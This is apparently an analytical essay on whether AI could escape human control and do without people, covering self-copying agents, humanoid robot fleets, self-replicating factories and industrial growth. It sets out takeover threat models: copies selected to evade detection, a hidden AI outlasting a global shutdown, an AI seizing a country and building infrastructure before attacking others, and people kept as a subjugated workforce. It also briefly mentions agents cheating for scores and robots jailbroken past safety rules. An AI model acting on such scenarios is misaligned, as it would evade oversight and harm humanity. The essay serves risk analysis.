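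The best evidence that such changes can improve replication itself comes from Anthropic's device tests, in which each generation passed written advice to the next. This is inheritance with improvement, but each generation worked out its advice deliberately, and competition between lineages did not determine which advice survived. Nobody has yet published a case of self-copying agents evolving outside tests.

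Gil expects evolution to move fast once it starts, because software doesn't wait for slow biological reproduction. Suppose one copy in a thousand carries a change that lets it double every four days instead of five. The ratio of changed copies to the others then doubles every 20 days, and the changed copies make up half the population after about 200 days. If copying took an hour and the change gave the same proportional advantage, they would reach half in less than two days. Gil is therefore right about machines with fast chips, but a population on household devices would reproduce more slowly than most bacteria.

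Selection favours the variant with the largest r − c, its growth rate minus its removal rate. That isn't always the greediest variant, because a copy that takes more computing power is easier to notice. Suppose a greedy variant would double every four days without removals but loses 15% of its copies a day. Its population would then double only about every 30 days. A quiet variant that would double every five days without removals but loses 10% a day would double about every 18 days and eventually outnumber the greedy one. The example is invented, but it suggests that removal would select for copies that are hard to detect. They might do less harm each day than greedy ones, but they would be harder to eliminate.

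### Who does the selecting?

The best-known version of the evolutionary argument doesn't depend on AI systems copying themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) reasons that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic to other species. He therefore expects the most successful AI agents to have undesirable traits. If they also became more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

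*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, calls traits "selfish" if they expand AI's influence at the expense of humans, whether or not a system intends this. An AI that helps people build smarter but less understandable successors counts as selfish, because people end up with less control. Companies can select for such traits just by replacing each model with a more useful one and giving it more of the work. This could permanently disempower people even if no AI copied itself, because the companies would do the copying.

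Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that when people direct it, it resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to the domestication of dogs, in which people chose friendly and obedient animals. He thinks even fierce competition between AI companies is unlikely to make their products selfish. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) supports part of this. It treats how AI systems design their successors as a property of the systems, but assumes that people will, at least at first, decide which lineages get computing power.

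Boudry nonetheless takes selection seriously. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls it a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, one that works as well in computers as in living things. He finds it strange that other researchers neglect it in favour of the argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, an argument he thinks rests on contested assumptions. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper he discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, warns that evolving AI could bring about a major transition in the history of life. His published reply, *Domesticated, not feral*, says that evolvable AI is "not yet" a Darwinian threat.

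Breeders and AI companies can select only for behaviour they observe. OpenAI's agents learned to get good scores by cheating, and a company that keeps whichever model looks most helpful may likewise end up with one that is good at looking helpful. This weakens the comparison with dogs, although the company can still examine the model, change its training or withdraw it.

Self-copying would remove that remaining control if the copies found their own computers. No company would then decide which copies continued, and whatever spread best would become common. Boudry's reassurance holds only while people control reproduction, so his argument and Hendrycks's would no longer conflict about self-copying agents outside anyone's control.

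### Competence at surviving

Blair Fix doubts that such a population could last. In June 2023, he argued on his blog Economics from the Top Down that evolution rewards competence at surviving and reproducing, not intelligence. Bacteria, for example, live in extreme environments without knowing any chemistry. Machines depend on people for energy and repairs, so he predicts that ChatGPT would go extinct if someone let it loose. He puts the existential risk from any AI without a self-sustaining body at "precisely zero".

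One of Fix's own examples, the virus, weakens his prediction. Viruses have no metabolism and can't reproduce without a host cell, yet they have flourished for a very long time. Software can likewise survive on computers that people power and repair, as ordinary computer worms have for decades. In the 2026 tests, AI also showed some of the practical competence that Fix thought it lacked, though only against easy targets.

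His point about dependence, which Gil also makes, is a much stronger argument against extinction. An AI that needs people to run its power stations and chip factories can't outlive them, and copying itself onto more television boxes brings it no closer to having its own.

### What a surviving copy could do

The people who worry most about persistence assume the AI is also very intelligent. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* recounts an exercise in Washington in which an AI openly went rogue. The players, who included AI researchers and former officials, unplugged all the servers in the world but still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would find a way to rebuild its power by hacking or manipulating people.

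The players reached that verdict by discussion, so it is only as strong as their assumption that the AI could outwit everyone. The exercise does show how persistence would help such an AI, which could survive as a few hidden copies and wait. Today's self-copying models would gain much less from waiting, because a copy with fixed weights doesn't improve while defenders get better models to hunt for it.

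However, a hidden copy may be able to control more in five years than it can now if people connect more vehicles, robots and water systems to networks. In the RAND exercises, the rogue agents could kill people and seize factories because the scenario placed such systems within their reach.

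## What would human-shaped robots add?

An android could let an AI use machines that aren't connected to a network. It could turn a key, open a valve by hand or drive a truck with no computer in it, so keeping equipment offline would no longer protect it. This is the best reason to treat human-shaped robots as the decisive step. It differs somewhat from Gil's argument, because his examples, such as drones and robots that build power plants, don't depend on a human shape.

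### A body that fits the world's tools

Venkatesh Rao explains in an essay on robots that Isaac Asimov justified the human-shaped robots in his fiction partly by their ability to work in places built for people. Rao compares a fixed spanner, which turns one size of nut with great force, with a hand, which can turn almost anything, but weakly. Similarly, a human-shaped robot does most jobs worse than a specialised machine but can attempt far more of them.

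*On Humanoid Robots*, an online essay, applies this to settings from cockpits to operating theatres. The drills and surgical tools already exist, so the makers of a machine that could hold them would not have to redesign each one and get the new version approved. Robot companies make the same argument when selling their products. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes the head of Figure, an American manufacturer, who would rather build "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks" than millions of specialised machines.

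These arguments for building androids become a warning only if an AI wants to use the tools against people. Christopher Butler, in *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* (2025), argues that people will lose control of the world once a superintelligent AI can move about in it, and he wants an international treaty against giving AI robot bodies. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay from an online forum, predicts that an AI intent on replacing humanity would use androids "not as weapons but as operators of human machinery".

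The strongest form of the argument is that people have spent centuries filling the world with factories, vehicles, laboratories and weapons that any able body can operate, so whoever controls enough such bodies can use them all without having to build them.

But a robot with the right body for using a tool would still need access to it. Guards and locks keep nearly all humans out of arsenals, even though human hands fit everything inside, and an android would at first face the same barriers. Butler's treaty would also keep AI out of power grids, aircraft, cars and even the fixed robots in car factories, so he fears AI control of physical machinery in general.

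### One android and twenty thousand

The danger androids add depends partly on how many there are. A single android with the strength and skill of a capable adult could do roughly what that adult could do, and people could stop it the same way, by locking it out or outnumbering it. In Sotos's model, it would count as one more actor among thousands. A cleverer controller might make it more dangerous than that, but its body could still do only about as much physical work as one person's.

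Androids under the AI's control wouldn't refuse or call the police, however many it used, which gives them an advantage over groups of people. In the example of the twenty human helpers, the chance that none of them refused or raised the alarm was only about 12%.

There are still few human-shaped robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports about 16,000 installations that year, the first with a significant number. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same firm's later figures, adds more than 38,000 robots shipped between January and September 2026. That makes about 54,000 in under two years, ignoring any that have since broken down.

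Other counts differ by up to about a fifth. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's count of just over 13,000 for 2025. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites the firm Smart Analytics Global's count of roughly 19,100 for the first half of 2026, compared with Counterpoint's count of over 22,000. One Chinese company, AgiBot, accounts for much of the total. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had produced 20,000 by September.

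| Fleet | Robots | People per robot |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot's production up to September 2026 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| All humanoids since the start of 2025 | about 54,000 | about 150,000 |
| Counterpoint Research's forecast of the total by 2027 | over 100,000 | under 80,000 |
| One robot for every four people | 2 billion | 4 |

There are 150,000 people for each robot, so the robots couldn't overpower humanity even if they all turned hostile at once. Numbers matter less if the robots are well placed, since small groups of people have overthrown governments. A few thousand robots guarding a capital would be more dangerous than 54,000 scattered around the world, though mainly to that country's government.

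A fleet could also do harm without a hostile controller, if all its robots had the same fault. Suppose each of 20,000 robots has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous malfunction on any given day. If the malfunctions are independent, about two robots fail per day, and the chance that 20 or more fail on the same day is less than one in a trillion. Now suppose all 20,000 run the same model, with a flaw that the same event triggers in every robot. The fleet then runs for 27 years on average without a malfunction before all 20,000 robots fail at once.

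The average is two failures a day in both cases, but only the first gives people regular warnings and accidents small enough to deal with. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about institutions that depend on shared models, where failures may be correlated instead of isolated. Real fleets fall somewhere between the two cases. Counterpoint Research (2026) describes three separate product lines at AgiBot alone. AgiBot and its rival Unitree together made about three quarters of the robots shipped in the first half of the year, but only 55% of those shipped in the third quarter. But a shared model also lets the maker repair the whole fleet with one update if it finds the flaw in time.

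### What the robots are doing

Most of these robots don't do the kind of work the android argument is about. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) breaks down Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026 by use. Shows and entertainment accounted for 33.6% of the robots, research and recording training data for 27%, and guiding visitors in public places for 19%. Factories accounted for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%, together about 3,900 robots.

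Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, attributes more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial applications". The two firms may be classifying the same robots differently, since a robot that a theme park rents to greet visitors is in commercial use. The research firm IDC's (2026) findings are closer to Counterpoint's, with performances, education, data collection and guided tours making up more than 85% of deployments.

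Some of the machines, such as AgiBot's G series, run on wheels, and El Diario Web reports that Unitree has objected for months to counting such robots as humanoids. Shipment figures also don't show how many robots work without a remote operator. That matters more here than whether they have legs, because a robot steered by a person gives an AI nothing that the person couldn't give it.

### Running and folding towels

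Robots have become much better at moving their bodies than at using their hands. In Nautilus' May 2026 interview *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says they can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a human but can't tie a shoe or chop vegetables. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* notes, however, that the robot that ran the half marathon had its own lane on a track mapped in advance, with a human crew following in case something broke.

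Goldberg's colleagues are mostly sceptical as well. At a conference in China, about 80% of some 3,000 attendees voted that humanoid robots would not replace most human workers by 2050, and the share rose to 90% after a debate. Goldberg attributes the rise mainly to an argument that earlier inventions had not changed unemployment. The vote is therefore partly a forecast about jobs, and is weaker evidence of what the robots will be physically able to do.

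The best recent result in unfamiliar surroundings comes from Figure, a robot manufacturer. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure says its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not seen before. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. A version of the model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%.

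At a 56% success rate per task, a robot's chance of completing twenty tasks in a row without a failure is about one in 100,000, compared with 12% for human helpers. This comparison is unfair to robots in one respect, because a robot that drops a towel can pick it up and try again, whereas a helper who has called the police can't undo the call. But in some of the tasks that would matter most in a catastrophe, such as handling a dangerous virus, dropping an object can't be undone either.

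### A year in a factory

Robots do better when their surroundings stay the same. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese wheel-bearing workshop where about a dozen Kuavo robots, made by Leju, load parts into machines. After a year they had handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. At first they couldn't hold the parts steadily, and fixing this took around 15,000 practice grasps.

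The output is modest. At 35 to 40 seconds per part, the 60,000 parts took about 580 to 670 hours to load, or roughly 50 hours per robot over the whole year. A skilled worker, who takes about 15 seconds per part, could have loaded them all in 250 hours, a little over six weeks of full-time work. At a 98% success rate, a robot would fail on one part in 50, or about once every half hour of loading.

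UBTech, another Chinese maker, makes a similar admission. According to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, the company puts the productivity of its Walker S2 at 30% to 50% of a human worker's, and a person has to change the robot's hands between different kinds of task. Executives interviewed for *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) concede that the machines struggle when a task departs from their programmed routines. These admissions are more credible than most company statements because they go against the companies' interests. They are also consistent with the views of outside analysts such as Counterpoint's Ethan Qi, who in December still described factory and warehouse deployments as proof-of-concept, according to IT之家.

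How quickly this could change depends on whether software or hardware limits the robots more. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI and extinction, argues that software is the greater limit today. If so, a much better model could make the existing fleet far more capable overnight, as RAND's warning about a software update assumes. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% supports this view, because it came from comparing models trained on different data. The Walker's interchangeable hands count against it, because a software update can't improve a robot's fingers. A sudden advance in AI would most likely make the fleet much better at using its existing hardware, which would still be rather poor.

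### Batteries and connections

An android also has to recharge. Blake (2026), in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, gives a running time of two to four hours, compared with factory shifts of eight to twelve. The article comes from a small trade site and isn't an independent measurement, but if the figure is about right, a fleet that lost access to its chargers would stop the same day. Some of UBTech's demonstration robots can change their own batteries, but they would still need charged ones, which today means electricity from a grid that people run.

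How people can stop a fleet of robots depends on where the model controlling it runs. If the model runs on a distant server, people can cut off its guidance to every robot by switching off the server or breaking the connection. If it runs on a computer inside each robot, they have to stop the robots one at a time or wait for the batteries to run down. Makers use both arrangements. On-board control makes it harder for an outsider to take over thousands of robots and direct them from moment to moment. It offers less protection against a harmful update that has already reached the robots, because they could keep acting on it after losing contact with whoever sent it.

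### Machines without a human shape

An AI doesn't need a human-shaped body to act on the physical world, which counts against the view that bodies are decisive. People can act for it, for pay or because it persuades them, and they can already do manual tasks such as tying a shoe. Software also runs trains, power stations and production lines, and an agent that controls the software can stop a train without human help. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, are therefore wrong to write that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands".

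For most purposes, specialised machines are better too. A fixed robotic arm can do a loading cycle like the Kuavo's in about 10 seconds, faster than either the android or the worker. City News Service explains that small manufacturers choose the android because they often change what they make, and a fixed arm doesn't adapt easily to new tools. An AI that wanted large amounts of one product would have no reason to choose the android.

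Weapons don't need a human shape either. Drones are built to fly without a pilot on board, so an AI doesn't need a humanlike body to fly one. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, note that militaries already have AI-controlled drones designed to kill, though fully autonomous robots are not yet widely used in combat. They also cite experiments in which researchers got commercial robots and driving assistants to ignore their safety rules, including rules against deliberately hitting people. The machines included four-legged robots and cars.

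Even in buildings, a human shape helps less than it seems to. Science Focus' *It isn’t always the best idea to design robots* cites the roboticist Laurel Riek's point that a simple robot on wheels can go anywhere a wheelchair can. Legs are useful mainly where wheelchairs can't go, such as on ladders, rubble and old staircases. In a modern hospital or laboratory, a wheeled robot with two good arms would serve an AI nearly as well as a human-shaped one, and engineers could build it sooner.

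### Doing without people

Human-shaped robots are best suited to the varied repairs that keep everything else working. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI observed that few if any robots had the agility to mend overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. These jobs are spread across thousands of locations, and no two breakdowns are quite alike, so a specialised machine for each would be of little use. One reader suggested banning robots that could do these jobs, so that computers would still depend on people.

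Worrying about human-shaped robots in particular makes sense if the fear is that AI will dispense with humanity. The forum essay on robotic infrastructure argues that an AI could kill everybody, itself included, without any robots, and that it could also rule the world without them by keeping people as its workforce. It would need its own robots only if it wanted to continue in a world without people. Androids would then save it a lot of construction, because they could run existing power stations and workshops as they are. But they would not be essential, because an AI with enough time and enough other machines could rebuild those places for wheeled robots and fixed arms if nobody stopped it.

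Somebody would probably try to stop it, since an AI building a private workforce of that size would be hard to miss. The same essay therefore mentions a world in which people have already built the fleet themselves, with a robot in every household. That world is a long way off. Even if shipments kept tripling every year, as they roughly did in 2026, the total would not pass a billion until 2035. IDC and Smart Analytics Global both expect only about half a million shipments in 2030, whereas tripling would give four million.

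Permanent disempowerment could come with far fewer robots. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots would make employers less dependent on human labour and less responsive to workers' needs, and might eventually help someone carry out a coup. Rulers have always needed soldiers who obey and workers who turn up, and both can refuse. A drone army and automated factories would remove some of that dependence, and androids would remove more, because they could also replace guards, drivers and repair crews. People who lost the power to refuse would be no better off if the robots obeyed a human ruler instead of an AI.

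## Could machines maintain and reproduce themselves without people?

No existing group of machines can maintain and reproduce itself without people. No known law of logic or physics rules this out, so the obstacles are practical. The machines would have to make every part they use, including computer chips, and carry out every repair. How long they will need people matters because an AI that depends on people has a reason not to kill them all.

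### Von Neumann's machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. There seemed to be a good argument that it couldn't. To build the copy, the machine needs a description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description twice. His design has three parts: a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions without interpreting them, and a description of the constructor and the copier. The constructor follows the description to build a new constructor and copier. The old copier then gives the new machine a copy of the description. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, but von Neumann designed this before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

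Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe the physical version of von Neumann's design. The machine moves through a "sea" of spare parts, following instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, throws it back if it isn't, and joins the right parts together. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape onto the blank tape of its offspring and switches the offspring on. Von Neumann seems to have found this version too informal to convince a determined sceptic. He designed a second version on a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, and proved mathematically that a pattern on the grid could reproduce itself.

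The proof answers the logical objection, but it assumes that somebody supplies the parts. If the parts are complete enough, reproduction becomes trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. An android that assembled other androids from ready-made limbs and computers would do something harder, but it would still depend on whoever made them.

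### A factory on the Moon

The same NASA report, which came out of a ten-week summer study in 1980, describes a factory that would start from raw rock. A team of four in the study designed it to land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed". Robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for the floor and dig up more soil as raw material. Chemical plants would extract the elements, other machines would cast and cut the parts, and assembly robots would fit them together under a canopy of solar cells. The team assumed the seed could make its own weight in new machinery every working year.

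Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain why self-replicating machinery appealed to NASA. An earlier working group had calculated how long 100 tons of machinery on the Moon would need to make a million tons of solar cells. Ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while machinery that first made more of itself would take less than 20.

NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the project, so nobody has tested the design. The team's estimates were also very rough, with the seed needing anywhere from about half a megawatt to 11.5 megawatts of power. The factory might still have involved people, since the team suggested that workers on Earth could control it remotely, or even that people could live in it and help it reproduce.

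### The last few per cent

Freitas and Merkle assess a system's closure by asking whether it can supply its own parts, materials, energy and information, where "information" means the ability to direct all the work. They think machines can achieve 100% closure and offer the factories of the United States as proof, since together these can make more factories.

But people run those factories. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system which builds all of its own structure is self-replicating whether people or computers control it. That definition is sensible for an engineer working out how much cargo to send to the Moon, but it doesn't help us judge whether AI could outlive humanity, because the AI would have to replace the people who control and repair the machines.

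Early studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90% to 96% closure was attainable for particular products. Engineers call the remaining parts "vitamins", because people likewise have to get vitamin C from outside their bodies. If a system can make a share c of its own weight, each ton of imported parts is enough for

1 / (1 − c)

tons of new machinery. That is 10 tons at 90% closure, 25 at 96% and 100 at 99%. For a lunar factory with regular deliveries from Earth, each of these improvements saves a great deal of money. For an AI that has killed its suppliers, 99% closure is not much better than 90%, because a robot without its computer is useless however much of the rest the AI can make.

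The last few per cent are the hardest because filling each gap takes a new machine, whose own parts may create further gaps. Chips are the worst case. Freitas and Merkle describe chip-making equipment that weighs several tons and produces a few ounces of chips, about 1/35,000 of its own weight. A self-reproducing system would also have to make this equipment and the machines that build it.

One way round the problem is to use simpler electronics. Alex Ellery has proposed a self-replicator that would 3D print its main parts, electric motors and vacuum tubes (the glass components that early computers used instead of transistors). Tubes might be good enough to control a digger, but a modern AI model would still need chips. A single H100 chip contains about 80 billion transistors, too many to realistically replace with tubes.

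Even ordinary metalwork is hard to automate completely. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining. Its robotic cells cut, cleaned and measured parts, but people still had to be there. The commenter says nobody has automated some typical machinists' jobs, such as replacing worn cutting tools and pulling out tangles of metal shavings, and blames the lack of an AI that can control a robot arm well enough, not the arm itself. If that is right, better software could close this gap fairly quickly.

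Software may have more trouble with knowledge that nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee consider what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee, a journalist, thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the chip factories working again, because thousands of specialists know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover the rest by trial and error. Rediscovery depends on the AI having time to experiment before its existing chips wear out.

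### How fast robots could multiply

A system with full closure could grow exponentially. Suppose, purely for illustration, that building a robot takes 4,000 robot-hours in all, including the mining, the parts and a share of the factories and power stations. Suppose also that each robot works 8,000 hours a year, so it can build two more robots in that time. If H is the number of hours needed to build a robot and h the number of hours each robot works per year, the stock doubles every

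(H / h) × ln 2

years, which here is about four months. Ten thousand robots would become four million in three years.

Robots also wear out. If they last L years on average, the growth rate falls from h / H to h / H − 1 / L. This makes little difference when robots are quick to build, but the effect becomes large as build time increases, as shown in the illustrative figures below.

| Robot-hours to build one robot | Doubling time if robots never wear out | Doubling time if they last three years |
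|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 months | 5 months |
| 8,000 | 8 months | about a year |
| 16,000 | 17 months | about 4 years |
| 40,000 | 3.5 years | Never, because the stock shrinks |

The number of robots will shrink unless the average robot lasts long enough to build its own replacement. That takes six months if the job requires 4,000 hours of work, and five years if it requires 40,000. Durability is therefore important, and it is Lee's main doubt about today's robots. He points out that a prototype may need repairs after a few days of use, while a human body can work for decades.

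Nobody knows how many hours of human work it takes in total to make a robot. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories making ten million humanoid robots a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. If each works 2,000 hours a year, that is 8 to 24 hours per robot, counting only work in the robot factories themselves. If the total is near 4,000 hours, almost all of it goes into parts, materials, energy and buildings.

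Growth is much slower if even one essential part has to come from people. Suppose each robot needs one such part and people supply 10,000 a year. However fast the robots work, their number can grow by only 10,000 a year. After three years, the original 10,000 robots would have grown to 40,000 instead of four million. If robots lasted three years on average, there could never be more than 30,000.

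An AI could prepare for the loss of its suppliers by hoarding parts, and chips are light enough to store in large numbers. Suppose it had ten spare sets of chips for every robot and each set lasted five years. A fleet that stayed the same size could run on these spares for 50 years, if they didn't deteriorate in storage. A fleet that doubled every four months would use them up in about 14 months. Being unable to make chips is therefore a much greater obstacle to growth than to survival, at least for a few decades.

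### The industrial explosion

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses economic statistics rather than invented numbers. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and argues that such an AI could also operate robots. He then asks how fast an economy could grow if it manufactured its own workers.

His data come from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. To find the fastest possible growth, Binder uses another of von Neumann's ideas. In simplified form, the calculation looks for the largest growth rate g at which some mix of industries satisfies

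x ≥ (A + D + gK) x.

Here x is the output of every industry, A is what the industries use up for each unit of output, D is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and K is the equipment and buildings they need to produce each unit. A higher g requires setting aside more output for new equipment, and if g is too high, the economy no longer makes enough of something.

Assuming American production methods from 2017, Binder calculates that an automated economy would double in roughly a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. The robots and chips that replace workers make up so little of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result. Growth would be much slower at first in today's economy, because it has few robots and not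 enough of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

The most obvious objection is that robots as skilled as people don't exist yet. Binder assumes them in his calculation, so it can't be used to predict when the explosion would begin. He argues that the hardware is good enough based partly on remote-controlled machines, which have handled radioactive material since the 1940s and performed surgery. These examples show that a machine can do skilled work under competent control, but not that it can do so for years without a human mechanic.

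The tables' industry-wide averages can hide a product that only one company in the world makes, such as the machines that print the most advanced chips. Binder replies to worries about raw materials by pointing out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth very little. This is a good answer if an input becomes more expensive, but not if it becomes unavailable, because an input can be essential even when it makes up a tiny share of the total, as vitamin C does in people's diets.

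Other critics expect that some tasks will be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But if those workers were dead, the tasks that still needed them would go undone and the machine economy would stop. An industrial explosion could therefore happen while machines still depended on people.

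How fast the growth begins also depends on factory capacity. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, creating nearly unlimited demand. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, if all goes well, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire current output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

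Unlike advanced chips, reducers don't require clean rooms or nanometre precision, so manufacturers can expand production fairly easily. Denain and Rivière also assume people run everything. They leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after people have deployed many capable robots. Their forecast therefore covers the years before Binder's explosion and doesn't contradict it.

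Governments might forbid such an economy, but Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed it would soon be far richer and better armed than the others. *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Forethought's interview with him, gives his estimate that the economy would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. His argument about competition is plausible for a ban on robots in general, since he estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who earns $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The argument is less convincing for a ban on only the final step to a system that needs no people, because competitors gain little from that step while human workers are available.

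### When machines might stop needing people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed that final step as a milestone for forecasters. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This is the machine economy, the sixth case set out at the beginning. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

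Lee puts the chance that machines will be able to maintain and reproduce themselves without people within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. His forecast and Cotra's are both personal judgements, and they differ mainly on how long physical progress takes. Lee cites a small delivery robot that he saw working well six years earlier. It still isn't in common use, even though, as far as he could tell, it needed no further hardware breakthrough. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, so she expects rapid progress in AI to carry over to them.

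They also disagree about whether machines will take over the last tasks. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because specialised machines with a human helper are cheaper than robots that can do everything. Helpers would be needed at mines, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to write code, write essays and hold conversations.

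Lee's view fits the incentives better while human labour is cheap, since a company has no reason to pay for a robot to replace the last helper at a remote mine. But Cotra's mechanism doesn't require anyone to aim for self-sufficiency. If a general-purpose robot became cheaper than the helper, the company would buy it for the ordinary work, and it would do the rare tasks as well.

### Gray goo

Very small machines might not need an industrial economy to reproduce. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined replicators that assemble copies of themselves from individual molecules. If one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours, provided the raw materials didn't run out. Drexler warned that tough replicators able to feed on almost anything could destroy the biosphere, a possibility he called "gray goo".

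Gray goo is the only scenario in which reproduction alone would be enough to kill everyone. The replicators would not need intelligence, human-shaped bodies or access to human tools. But they would need nearly complete closure in the open environment, and nobody has built anything like them. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the laws of chemistry make such assemblers impossible. Bacteria show that something very small can reproduce using common materials, but not that engineers could build a version that outcompetes all other life.

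Drexler said in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He thought it had made the public afraid of ordinary nanotechnology, which doesn't involve self-replicating machines. In a paper that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need such machines, because a desktop factory with specialised machines in fixed positions would be simpler and more efficient. If nobody needs to build replicators, an accident is much less likely, but a person or an AI could still build them on purpose if they turned out to be possible.

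For that reason, small replicators still appear in arguments about AI. Cotra and Lee discuss whether a very intelligent AI might direct people and robots in a lab to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee thinks it might take a new kind of technology and decades of work. There are no experiments that could settle this, so the industrial route is a better basis for judging how much AI depends on people.

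### Would an AI spare the people it needs?

Gil and Fix argue that today's AI couldn't last without the people who maintain it. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep AI systems running.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how an AI that wanted the world to itself would end this dependence. The AI would first gain control of one country with the help of people there, then build robots, power supplies and chip factories, and only then attack everyone else. According to the essay, chip factories would be the main difficulty, and the AI would be most vulnerable during the building period, since other countries could bomb its data centres or cut off its electricity.

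The essay suggests that building the infrastructure might take about a year, but also says that it would have to become comparable in size to the world economy. These two claims conflict. If the AI began with a thousandth of the world economy and doubled it every year, as in Binder's estimate, it would need ten years to reach that size. An economy that large would be very hard to hide for so long, so people would probably have years of warning.

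An AI's dependence on people deters it from harming them only if it has a reason to keep running. An AI whose goal can be completed may lose nothing if it stops working afterwards. For example, an agent whose task ends on Friday has no reason to keep power stations working after that.

An AI that did want to survive could also misjudge whether it could do without people. Engineers look for parts that a system can't make for itself, but a complicated system may have gaps that nobody notices until supplies stop. The only full test is to run it without people. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because robots do most of the work and it's unclear how much the few remaining people matter. An AI that attacked and killed people during this period might find out a year later that it couldn't make a chemical it needed, and then break down itself.

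An AI that depends on people may not need all of them. If 50 million workers were enough to keep it running, it would need about 0.6% of humanity. The real number would be higher, because the workers would need food, medicine and someone to bring up the next generation. But the AI's dependence gives it a reason to protect only the people it needs, and it doesn't have to leave them free. Lee describes a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He hopes that people wouldn't put up with this, but thinks it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone. If such a society lasted, humanity would survive but be permanently disempowered.

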